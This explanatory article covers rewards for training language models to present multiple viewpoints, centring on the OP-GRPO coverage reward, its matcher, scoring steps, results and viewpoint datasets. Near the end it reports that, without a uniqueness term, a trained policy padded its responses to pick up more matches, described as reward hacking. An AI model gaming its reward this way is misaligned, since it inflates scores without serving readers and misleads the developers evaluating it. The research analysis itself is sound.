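# Rewarding language models for viewpoints: matching a fixed list or seeking new ones

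## What does it mean to reward a model for covering viewpoints?

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI research that deals with questions on which people disagree. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, and on a contested question different people intend different things. A language model asked about gun control, or about closing a street to cars, can pick a side, decline to answer, or give several positions with the reasons for each. Researchers who want the last of these can train for it directly by giving the model a higher score when its answer contains more viewpoints, where a viewpoint is a distinct position together with its central reason.

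Someone then has to decide which viewpoints count. One approach is to draw up a list beforehand, called the reference set, and give each response a coverage reward based on how much of the list it expresses. The list is closed if nobody can add to it during training. The alternative is a diversity reward, which needs no list and is higher when the model's text differs from its other outputs. The two approaches differ largely in how they treat an unlisted view, one that appears in a response but matches nothing in the reference set.

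### Policy, reward and the KL penalty

Researchers call the model they are training the "policy". For any prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses, and training changes those probabilities. For example, a policy asked a hundred times whether a city should close more streets to cars might argue in favour sixty times, argue against thirty times, and give both sides ten times.

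The shifting works by trial and error. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the method with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, it learns to heat the room when the room is cold, because doing so has brought more reward. With a language model, the program samples a response to a prompt, computes a reward for it (a single number), and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The reward usually applies to the whole response, not to individual sentences. If the ten two-sided answers about car-free streets score higher than the ninety one-sided ones, two-sided answers will become more common. But the method can only reinforce what the policy actually produces, so it can't reward a viewpoint that never appears in a sample, however high the reward would have been.

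Training of this kind starts from a model that already writes fluent and mostly sensible text. Optimizing hard for the reward can ruin this, because the policy may drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The common safeguard is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The training program subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model, and a coefficient, usually written β, scales that penalty. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, while a smaller one lets it move further to increase the reward.

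The penalty is no longer universal. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that recent recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) keep it in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, where they train small models with a coverage reward.

### Three kinds of pluralism

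"Representing disagreement" can mean several things, and a model can do well at one while failing at another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard division into Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Some of its hypothetical residents want to expand them broadly, some want to expand them with exemptions, and others want to keep current access.

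An Overton-pluralistic model gives all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

Under steerable pluralism, the model instead follows a condition that somebody sets. If it is told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, it explains that priority and answers in line with it, but doesn't have to mention other views. The test is whether the answer is faithful to the condition.

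Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population do. If half of the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, a model asked the question many times should give those answers in roughly those shares. This is the right property for simulating a survey but a poor one for informing a single reader, because a position with 2% support would come up in only about one answer in fifty.

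Coverage rewards aim at Overton pluralism, so they depend on which answers belong inside the Overton window. Sorensen and colleagues include "reasonable" answers, meaning those that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence for them or that "significant swaths of the population would agree" with. They define a correct answer separately, as one that can be verified conclusively or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept. They also allow further top-down restrictions, for example to ensure safety.

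Because of the "or" in that definition, a viewpoint has to pass only one of the two tests. A hypothesis that hardly anyone has heard of can qualify on evidence alone, and a belief can qualify just because it is popular, since nothing in the wording clearly excludes it when the evidence points the other way. A moral position that few people hold may fail both tests, however well somebody could argue for it, because evidence seldom even suggests an answer to moral questions. Wu and Bodhwani use a somewhat wider standard and ask whether people actually support a viewpoint *or regard it as defensible*. Under that standard, a new argument could qualify before it had any following, once people had heard it and found it worth taking seriously.

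Sorensen and colleagues also suggest how to find the window in practice. Researchers could survey a population, cluster the replies into candidate answers, and then poll again or set a minimum level of support to remove the unreasonable ones. This would produce the kind of list a coverage reward needs. They also mention the reverse, listing the *unreasonable* answers and checking responses against those. This option deserves much more attention than it gets, because it lets an unlisted view pass until somebody objects, whereas a list of reasonable answers gives that view no credit until somebody adds it.

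### Variety inside one response and variety across samples

One model might always answer the car-free streets question with the same short essay, which covers all three positions. Another might always give a one-sided answer, but switch sides from one sample to the next. The first model's viewpoints vary only within a response and the second's only across samples, but a researcher who pools a hundred outputs from each will find the same three positions in both sets.

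The two models are very different for the person who asks the question. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this point against much of the work on pluralism, which measures a set of responses and tacitly assumes that users see the whole set, when a user sees only one of them. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, either a set of responses or a single response that synthesises the whole set can be Overton-pluralistic.

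The two sorts of variety can also move in opposite directions. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base version of Llama 2, trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which its developer had trained further to be a helpful assistant. They sampled five answers from each model to each of 434 short controversial questions, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took a side. The chat model answered "both" far more often, but it was also much more likely to repeat the same stance across samples. Average word overlap between samples was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means identical vocabulary.

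The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long, and long texts on one topic tend to share words, so length may explain some of that rise. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were a quarter as long as the chat model's and its samples overlapped more (0.45). These models are old, so the result can't be used to predict how current ones behave. It does show that training can make a model's answers to the same questions both less diverse and more balanced.

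A coverage reward scores each response on its own, so it encourages variety within a response but does not penalize a model for giving the same response in every sample. Many diversity rewards instead compare a response with other samples. Such a reward could give full marks to five one-sided answers if each took a different side, even though a person who asked once would read only one of them. Variety across samples is also not enough for distributional pluralism, which requires each view's share of the samples to match its share in some population. Wu and Bodhwani point out that where nearly everyone agrees, a model that nearly always gives the same answer may be exactly right.

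### Coverage and validity

To score a response for Overton pluralism, one compares two sets: the viewpoints in the response, $\mathcal{O}_M$, and the viewpoints in the human-supported reference set, $\mathcal{O}_H$. Wu and Bodhwani define two measures:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|\mathcal{O}_M \cap \mathcal{O}_H|}{|\mathcal{O}_M|}$$

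Coverage and validity have the same numerator, the number of viewpoints that appear both in the response and on the list. Coverage divides it by the length of the list, and validity divides it by the number of viewpoints in the response. In information retrieval, these measures are called recall and precision.

Take an invented reference set of five viewpoints on car-free streets:

- expand them broadly, because the air will be cleaner
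- expand them with exemptions, because some people cannot manage without a car
- keep current access, because shops depend on it
- try closures at weekends only, because nobody yet knows the effects
- reopen the streets that are already closed, because the traffic has moved to poorer districts

A response gives the first three viewpoints on the list and adds a fourth that isn't on it, that the residents of each street should vote because they will live with the result. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, because it includes three of the five listed viewpoints. Its validity is 3/4, or 0.75, because three of its four viewpoints are on the list.

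If the response had proposed flooding the streets and giving everyone a canoe instead of holding a residents' vote, its scores would still be 0.6 and 0.75. The formulas only count matches, so they treat a sensible view missing from the list the same as a view nobody holds. If the list had included the residents' vote, the original response would have scored 4/6 for coverage (about 0.67) and 4/4 for validity with no change to its wording. Validity should measure the share of viewpoints that people hold or can defend. How well the share that match a list approximates this depends on how complete the list is.

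Coverage alone is a bad target. Wu and Bodhwani note that a system can look more pluralistic just by generating more views, including unsupported ones. A response that gave all five listed viewpoints and fifteen unsupported ones would have perfect coverage, and only its validity of 0.25 would reveal the problem. They also call for removing duplicates, since otherwise one position phrased three ways counts three times.

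All of this requires a matcher, a program or model that decides whether two pieces of text express the same viewpoint. People seldom phrase an opinion identically, so the overlap in the formulas always depends on a judgement about meaning. The list also depends on the judgement of the people who proposed the viewpoints and decided whether they were defensible, and on what happened when those people disagreed.

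Plain coverage counts every viewpoint equally, but a score can also weight each viewpoint by how many people hold it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its survey of Americans, where a question on gun control yielded six distinct viewpoints. A response that reflected only the call for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and one mixed position (about 5%) would cover two of the six and score 0.33. If viewpoints were weighted by the share of participants who held them, the same response would score about 0.66. Equal weights lower the score as much for omitting a small minority's view as for omitting the majority's, which is the point of Overton pluralism. They also make the score sensitive to how finely the researchers divide opinion, since splitting one group into two increases the number of viewpoints to cover.

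### Leaving out and letting in

A response or a list can leave out a view that people could defend, which lowers true coverage. It can also include a view that has no real support, which lowers true validity.

The main risk of a closed list is omission. If the residents' vote is missing from the reference set, a coverage reward gives no sample credit for mentioning it, so the policy isn't trained to do so. A closed list can also contain bad entries, but these are easier to fix because anyone who reads the list can see and remove them.

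Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured this asymmetry with language models as the reviewers. They planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and found that models caught wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as missing items. The raw ratio slightly overstates the contrast because reviewers also flag errors in correct lists. Net of those false alarms, the detection rate was 0.30 for wrong inclusions and 0.09 for omissions, and the second figure is hard to distinguish from zero. The researchers had constructed an answer key for their material, which is not available for opinions, but the explanation should still apply. A reviewer can see a wrong entry on the page, but to notice an omission it has to think of the missing item itself, which is the same task the list's author faced.

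A diversity reward mainly risks over-inclusion. The canoe proposal is very different from everything else the model has said about car-free streets, so a reward for difference would favour it, probably over the residents' vote, which has more in common with the ordinary positions. Removing the list also doesn't guarantee that defensible views get in. The policy can be rewarded for differing in any direction, so it may never come close to the view that somebody's neighbours hold.

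Including too many viewpoints can create what journalists call false balance, which means presenting an issue as more evenly contested than the evidence warrants. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window may have this effect. They suggest that a model could state how much support each answer has, but add that models at the time did this poorly. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large human evaluation of AI answers to political questions, reports false balance as one of the reasons readers disliked a response.

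Over-inclusions are visible, which may count in the diversity reward's favour, but catching them would take continual review. A reviewer can check a closed list once, before training starts, whereas a diversity reward keeps drawing out new unlisted views for as long as training runs. Someone, or more likely another model, would have to judge every one.

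## How does a closed-list reward work, and what does an unlisted view earn?

Fu and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to give several viewpoints on a topic without being asked. Most of the reward in their method, OP-GRPO (Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization), is a coverage reward. They describe the scoring in enough detail, including the size of each step, for readers to work out what a particular viewpoint would earn.

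Each training prompt describes a situation, such as playing video games when there is no work to do, and comes with a closed reference set of at least five viewpoints. These viewpoints come from a collection that a language model wrote and people checked. The policy has no access to the set and gets only the final score.

### Getting the viewpoints out of a response

A program has to divide a response into viewpoints before it can compare them with a list, and this is hard to do reliably with ordinary prose. Fu and colleagues therefore train the policy to write every response in two blocks. The first block gives each viewpoint in a set form: "In the perspective of", then a name such as "Autonomy", then an explanation. The second block is a summary for the reader in ordinary paragraphs. The coverage reward depends only on the first block.

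Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy learns this layout by imitating 16,000 examples that a larger model, Qwen3-14B, helped to write from the reference sets. This also trains it to produce the kind of viewpoint that the lists contain. During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, presumably this imitation-trained version.

The reward scores the first block of a response, but the reader sees the summary, so a viewpoint can earn credit without reaching the reader. In one published sample response, about stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed, the first block has thirteen viewpoints, including one that the redistribution would reduce economic inequality. The summary never mentions inequality, but if that viewpoint was on the list, it still earned full coverage credit. Fu and colleagues scored the summaries separately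 and found that their scores rose during training, so at least part of what the policy learns in the first block carries over to the summary.

### Deciding what counts as a match

The matcher is a sentence-embedding model, a small neural network that turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

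General-purpose models of this kind are not ideal, since two opposed opinions about car-free streets share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Fu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one on 15,328 triplets. Each triplet contains a viewpoint, a second sentence that makes the same point in other words, and a third that makes a different point about the same situation. Training moves the first two vectors closer together and pushes the third away. The program also replaces the prompt's most frequent words with placeholders, so that repeating them doesn't raise the similarity.

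The lines of the response then have to be paired with the entries on the list. If each line simply went to its most similar entry, three lines about struggling shops could all end up with the shops entry. OP-GRPO allows every line and every entry only one partner:

1. Compute the similarity of every line to every entry.
2. Discard all pairs below 0.70.
3. Accept the most similar pair that remains, and remove both its line and its entry.
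4. Repeat until no pairs are left.

Fu and colleagues call this mutual-best greedy matching because each line in an accepted pair must be the other's best available match. This condition holds automatically, since the highest similarity left in the table is also the highest in its own row and column. Any line without a partner at the end counts as an unlisted view.

### From matches to a score

The reward has three parts, for coverage, uniqueness and format. For coverage, the program divides the number of matched entries by the length of the list, then converts the result into points:

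| Share of the list matched | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 or more | 1.5 |

To score uniqueness, the program compares the lines of a response with one another, groups those that are too similar, and divides the number of groups by the number of lines. A response gets 0.3 points if this ratio is 1, 0.2 if it is above 0.8 but below 1, 0.1 if it is above 0.6 but no higher than 0.8, and nothing otherwise. The uniqueness score doesn't use the list, but it is much weaker than a full diversity reward because it covers only a single response and stops rising once no line repeats another.

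Format earns up to 0.2 points: 0.1 for marking the two blocks correctly, 0.05 for following the set form, and 0.05 for reusing the viewpoints' names in the summary. Near-duplicate lines carry a 0.2 penalty, enough to cancel the full format reward. A perfect response scores 2.0, three quarters of which comes from coverage.

Fu and colleagues prefer steps to a smooth scale because steps make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations in similarity. The steps also mean that some matches add no points, such as the third, fifth, seventh, ninth and tenth on a list of ten.

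### What each viewpoint earns

The invented list about car-free streets from the previous section has five entries, and neither the residents' vote (defensible) nor the canoes (absurd) is among them. Assuming a perfect matcher, this is what various responses would earn before the format points:

| Response | Coverage | Coverage points | Uniqueness points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed viewpoints | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
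| The same four, plus the residents' vote | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| The same four, plus the canoes | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| All five listed viewpoints | 5/5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Three listed viewpoints, plus the residents' vote | 3/5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Four listed viewpoints, one of them given twice | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| The same with the repetition, plus the residents' vote | 4/5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

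Adding the residents' vote or the canoes to a response that already has four listed viewpoints earns nothing. Adding the fifth listed viewpoint doesn't either, because the score reaches its maximum at four of the five. At that point, a listed view has no advantage over an unlisted one. A response with all five can replace one with the residents' vote without lowering its score, but if it drops a second, the score falls to 1.5.

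The last two rows show the only way an unlisted view can raise the score. Five lines with one repetition have a uniqueness ratio of 4/5, and adding a distinct line raises it to 5/6, just enough to reach the next step. A line about the canoes would raise the score as much as one about the residents' vote. Deleting the repeated line would raise it more than adding either, because that restores the full 0.3 and keeps the format points.

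### How training uses the scores

The score alone doesn't determine what the policy learns. For each prompt, the GRPO algorithm samples a group of responses, scores them all, and gives each one an "advantage" that depends on how it compares with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $K$ is the number of responses in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

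Suppose a group consists of the first four responses in the table. They all score 1.8, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the policy. The reward doesn't discourage mentioning the residents' vote, but the policy also doesn't learn that the vote was a better addition than the canoes, or that the fifth listed viewpoint would have been worth including.

If we replace the response that has all five viewpoints with the one that has three listed viewpoints and the residents' vote, the rewards are 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.5. The advantages are about +0.58 for each of the first three responses and −1.73 for the last. The response that included the residents' vote instead of a listed view becomes less likely, however good its argument for the vote was.

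Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. If three responses score 1.6 and one scores 1.7, the last gets an advantage of +1.73, just as it would if it were ahead by a full point. The small gain from diluting a repetition can therefore have a strong effect when nothing else separates the scores in the group. This probably matters only early on, because once a response without any repetition appears, it scores higher than those with diluted or undiluted repetition.

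Every word of a response gets the same advantage, so an unlisted view in a high-scoring response becomes more likely along with the rest of the response. This effect should average out over many prompts, unless the view tends to appear with listed ones. If it does average out, how often the trained policy mentions the residents' vote depends mostly on how often the starting model did.

### Guessing at an unseen list

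Because the policy has no access to the list, every viewpoint it writes is a guess. A wrong guess carries no penalty unless it repeats another line, and a right one may earn 0.3 points, so the sensible strategy is to write many distinct lines.

In the published sample about video games, the list had five entries and the trained model wrote ten viewpoints. In the one about the corrupt government, the list had ten entries and the model wrote thirteen viewpoints. Each entry can match only one viewpoint, so at least half of the viewpoints in the video game response were unlisted. That response's validity was therefore at most 0.5 by the list-based measure, but the reward does not include validity.

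Some of these extra lines add little. Both samples include a right to privacy, which has little to do with either situation. In the second, the "Right to property" and the "Duty not to steal" have nearly the same explanation, that it is wrong to take someone else's belongings without permission. The lists consist of values, rights and duties, and the policy may have learned which of these come up most often. An unlisted view has a fair chance of appearing if it resembles entries on many other lists. The residents' vote is a proposal about who should decide, so it would come up only if the lists for other prompts often contained such proposals.

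### When the matcher is wrong

Real matchers make mistakes in both directions, and one is to miss a listed viewpoint because of its wording. If a response defends the shops with a story about a baker going bankrupt, and the story's similarity to the shops entry is 0.66, the matcher counts the line as unlisted. This lowers the reward by 0.3 points if the response had four listed viewpoints but has no effect if it had five, so the cap can make up for one error on a list of this length. Over thousands of prompts, such misses would also train the policy to phrase its viewpoints the way the lists do.

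The opposite mistake is to credit an unlisted view as an entry it doesn't express. Suppose a response has one line about shops losing customers and another in favor of keeping access because delivery vans need the road. The first has a similarity of 0.88 to the shops entry. The second has a similarity of 0.79 to the shops entry and 0.72 to the entry on exemptions. The procedure matches the first line to the shops entry and then the second to exemptions, although the second is against expansion altogether. The response gets credit for a viewpoint it never mentions, and training reinforces the line that earned the credit.

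Fu and colleagues tested the matcher on viewpoints from their own dataset. They took questions with at least five reference viewpoints, paraphrased one to five of these by hand, and had the matcher identify which viewpoint each paraphrase came from. An answer counted only if every pairing was right. The fine-tuned matcher averaged 0.990. In a second set of tests, each question had three reference viewpoints and three to five candidate sentences, so some candidates matched none of the viewpoints. The matcher averaged 0.867 on this set and 0.944 across all eight tests.

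That is a strict standard, so the share of correct individual pairings must be higher. But the second set resembles a response with unlisted views, and there the matcher made at least one mistake in about one question in seven. The test sentences were also paraphrases of the entries, so they were probably easier to match than the looser wording a policy might use for the same idea. And 0.944 is the best result from a search over sixteen thresholds and seven scale-factor settings, so a fresh test would probably give a slightly lower figure.

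Language models did worse than the embedding model as matchers. Qwen3-8B, the best of the four that Fu and colleagues tried, had an accuracy of 0.816 and took about sixteen times as long per prompt. These were small models. A stronger one might well beat the embedding model, but it would need more compute for each of the many responses scored during training.

The quality of the matcher greatly affects the policy. Fu and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with four versions of the matcher and measured how well its responses covered lists of five (the measure is explained below). The model scored 54.6 with the full matcher, 42.0 when the matcher wasn't fine-tuned, 39.4 without one-to-one matching, and 30.1 without either. The untrained model scored 23.7 when asked only for an analysis and 33.2 when asked for several viewpoints, so training with the worst matcher helped less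 than changing the prompt.

### Results on lists like those used in training

The main evaluation uses an entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Fu and colleagues ran it on 2,000 held-out prompts, comparing each response with the reference viewpoints for that prompt. They report the average probability and the share of prompts for which it exceeded 0.33, both given here in per cent:

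| Model | Average score | Prompts above 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked only for an analysis | 16.6 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several viewpoints | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several viewpoints | 34.0 | 47.3 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 78.9 |

The strongest competitor is the system from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which uses six small "community" models, each fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news or social media. Each model comments on the prompt, and a larger model combines the comments into a single answer. *Modular Pluralism* reports that, on average, only 51.2% of the comments were reflected in the final answer. Fu and colleagues rebuilt the system with Qwen3-14B as the summariser, and their much smaller single model beat it by 19% in relative terms.

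This is a large improvement for a 3-billion-parameter model, but the comparison favours OP-GRPO. The prompt that asked the untrained models for several viewpoints suggested "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented" ones, while the lists contain items like autonomy and the duty to care for oneself. A model that followed the prompt would have spent much of its answer on history and technology, which earn little credit. A fairer prompt would have asked for the values, rights and duties at stake.

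The result also depends on the entailment model. With a second one, the OP-GRPO models still led clearly on lists of five, scoring 41 to 43 against 31 for Modular Pluralism. On lists of ten they scored 24.0, 25.8 and 27.1, and Modular Pluralism scored 26.0, ahead of two of the three. But Fu and colleagues write that their method "consistently outperforms" Modular Pluralism in all configurations. With a third entailment model, the OP-GRPO models led on both list lengths. Scores vary so much between entailment models (the same 3-billion-parameter model gets 43, 55 or 72 on lists of five) that they aren't a reliable measure of the percentage of viewpoints covered.

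In a separate test, GPT-5.4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The best OP-GRPO model averaged 4.65 and Modular Pluralism 4.40. This is some evidence that the coverage reward did not ruin the writing, but none of the five ratings measures which viewpoints a response contains.

A more serious problem is that the training lists and the test lists come from the same dataset. The test prompts were new to the models, but the lists were written in the same style and selected in the same way. A model could therefore do well on this test by learning what the dataset's makers tend to write down, without getting better at representing what people think. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups and that the trained models may inherit this bias. Modular Pluralism did not train on such lists, although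 its entailment test used the same dataset. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object to tests of this type in general, because checking responses against predefined values does not show which viewpoints people hold or whether those people feel represented.

The test does not show how training affects unlisted views. The entailment score would have stayed the same even if training had removed every defensible unlisted view from the model's responses. Measuring the effect would require counting these views before and after training, with human readers deciding which are defensible.

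### The case for keeping coverage dominant

At its caps, OP-GRPO weights coverage over uniqueness by 5 to 1. Fu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with other ratios. The table gives the entailment score and the percentage of distinct viewpoints for lists of five and ten:

| Coverage : uniqueness | Entailment, five | Distinct, five | Entailment, ten | Distinct, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
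| 1:0 | 53.9 | 91.4 | 42.1 | 89.8 |
| 5:1 | 54.6 | 97.7 | 42.3 | 98.0 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 98.5 | 37.1 | 98.7 |
| 1:1 | 43.7 | 99.0 | 32.0 | 99.2 |

A little weight on uniqueness removes most of the repetition without reducing coverage. More weight adds another point or so of distinctness but lowers entailment by between five and six points at 3:1 and between ten and eleven at 1:1. Fu and colleagues conclude that too much pressure for uniqueness pulls the model away from what people think. They argue that coverage should dominate because Overton pluralism is about matching real human viewpoints, and uniqueness is needed only to prevent redundancy.

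The numbers support the choice of 5:1 for this system, but they are weaker evidence against rewarding variety in general, because the entailment score may have dropped for another reason. A response with one viewpoint has a perfect uniqueness ratio of 1/1, and each added viewpoint risks repeating an earlier one. A heavy weight on uniqueness may therefore teach the policy to write fewer viewpoints rather than stranger ones. Counting the viewpoints in each response would show which happened. The argument against rewarding variety also assumes that the lists are a good record of human viewpoints. If they leave out much of what people think, a lower entailment score shows only that the model has moved away from the lists.

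When the uniqueness term was dropped altogether, responses kept getting longer from about the twentieth training step instead of leveling off as they did with the term. Fu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy raised its score in a way the designers didn't intend, here by padding its responses to pick up more matches. The extra length didn't improve test performance, as the entailment scores for 1:0 and 5:1 are nearly the same. The uniqueness term stops this padding by penalizing repetition, but it doesn't discourage extra lines that are distinct and unlisted, so a trained model can still write ten viewpoints for a list of five.

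Fu and colleagues also present their models as concise. The models' final answers average between 314 and 349 tokens (word pieces), compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism. These figures count only the summary block, which is the part the user reads, so the model writes more than they indicate.

### Results on somebody else's lists

One test, OvertonBench by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, uses lists of viewpoints from outside the training data. It has 60 questions, and each viewpoint corresponds to a group of survey participants who voted alike on one another's statements. In the original human study, participants rated how well a response represented their own view from 1 to 5, and a viewpoint counted as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4. The eight models in that study, all from 2025 or earlier, covered 35% to 41% of the viewpoints on average.

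When Fu and colleagues had a judge model predict the ratings, GPT-5.4 still scored slightly higher than OP-GRPO, 0.441 to 0.428. The difference is less than one question's worth of coverage out of sixty, so it may well be noise. Coming that close to a frontier model is a good result for a small one, but GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model and reached its score without a coverage reward.

Neither score is comparable with the human scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had validated Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, which predicted each participant's rating from that person's written opinion and their ratings of other responses. Its ranking of the models correlated well with the human ranking (0.88). Fu and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it the written opinion but none of the participant's other ratings.

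Fu and colleagues also changed the judge's prompt. The original was meant to predict whether a person would feel that the response as a whole represented their view, and they found that this often favours responses that take one side. Their version tells the judge to look for at least one clear viewpoint that matches the person's opinion, and not to mark a response down merely for including others. This is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, and they present it as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the benchmark. But it no longer measures whether people feel represented, and a person may not feel represented by a summary of thirteen viewpoints that gives theirs one sentence.

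## How much do the lists of viewpoints leave out?

OP-GRPO gives an unlisted view no coverage points, so a closed list does more damage the more defensible views it omits. Nobody can count the missing views directly, because no question has a complete list of opinions to compare against. But researchers build their lists in different ways, and each way has weaknesses that can be identified and sometimes quantified.

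### Lists written by a language model

Fu and colleagues took their training lists from ValuePrism, a dataset of situations that raise moral questions. For each situation, a language model had listed the values, rights and duties at stake, and people had reviewed the lists. Fu and colleagues put these entries into their set form and found many repeats. To remove them, they used an embedding model to pick out similar entries and a majority vote by language models to confirm which were duplicates. Where this left fewer than five viewpoints, a language model wrote more. In the finished dataset, OP-V2, 90.8% of samples were non-redundant, up from 48.0%.

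This fixed the repetition, but filtering can't add a missing view. The original entries and the top-up both come from language models, so a viewpoint can get into OP-V2 only if a language model produces it. The top-up also makes the length of a list hard to interpret, since five entries may mean that the situation raises five considerations or only that the program stopped at the minimum.

A list made up of values, rights and duties can also leave out other kinds of viewpoint. Someone who wants to try car-free streets at weekends because nobody yet knows the effects is making a point about evidence, which has no obvious place in such a list. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call ValuePrism "ungrounded in real human data". That is a little harsh, given the human review, but approving a machine-written entry is very different from volunteering an opinion.

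### Lists taken from online arguments

Debate sites and forums supply views that people volunteered. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users post arguments for and against a claim. Each topic has 4 to 18 opinions, with an average of 7.6. GPT-4o then wrote five longer versions of each opinion, using Reddit comments as a guide to style. The resulting 3,810 arguments may help a matcher recognize a view in unfamiliar wording, but they add no new viewpoints. Kialo also sorts every opinion into "pro" or "con", which suits a demand to keep current access better than a proposal to let each street vote.

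*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) builds its lists of viewpoints from Reddit comments. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 threads from three communities, which discuss economics, politics and whether somebody behaved badly in a personal conflict. Its evaluation method, PLURALEVAL, splits each comment into opinions that each make a single point, clusters the opinions, and summarizes each cluster as one viewpoint. A language model then judges which of these viewpoints a response expresses.

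Splitting the comments first is a good idea, because one comment often makes several points and a list of whole comments would hide some of them. The clusters also seem reasonably distinct, and human raters preferred them to those of a leading alternative method 65.5% of the time. The matcher is less reliable, agreeing with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. In most of its errors, it accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency doesn't undermine comparisons between models because it affects every model. That is plausible, but the coverage scores themselves are probably too high.

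When a user revealed a belief, models covered fewer of the opposing viewpoints on the lists. They also became worse at judging how popular viewpoints were. In one check on the threads about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two viewpoints fell from 77.4% to 71.2%.

A peer reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and not ideologically typical, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. Another reviewer asked for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know all the viewpoints in the crowd to judge coverage, which is hard to arrange.

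### A list built from a survey

Poole-Dayan and colleagues took a more controlled approach with OvertonBench, recruiting 1,208 English-speaking Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, and matching them to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from a study of perceived slant in language models. The other 45 come from a collection of questions that people around the world had asked chatbots, such as whether soulmates are real and whether piracy is theft.

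Each participant received three questions at random, and did the following for each one:

1. Write an opinion of 75 to 300 characters.
2. Read responses from eight language models and rate from 1 to 5 how well each represented the participant's own perspective.
3. Vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The first participants had nobody else's statements to vote on, so the researchers supplied some. For the political questions, these came from people in a pilot study. For the other 45 questions, a language model wrote eight statements for each, so machine-written opinions had some influence even here.

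The viewpoints come from grouping participants who voted similarly, using an algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for large online deliberations. The algorithm compares two people only on statements both voted on, creates new groups for people far from all existing ones, and merges groups that are close together. The researchers ran it with many settings for each question and kept the grouping with the best separation. This gave an average of 9.6 groups for political questions and 7.1 for the others. The political questions ranged from 3 groups (on trans rights) to 19 (on firing government workers).

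The groups reflect real differences, since participants approved 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But people can vote alike for different reasons. If one participant wants to keep car access to help the shops and another wants to keep it for delivery vans, they may land in the same group unless they vote on statements that separate the two reasons. Because a viewpoint, as defined here, includes its central reason, the list would then record only one of the group's two viewpoints.

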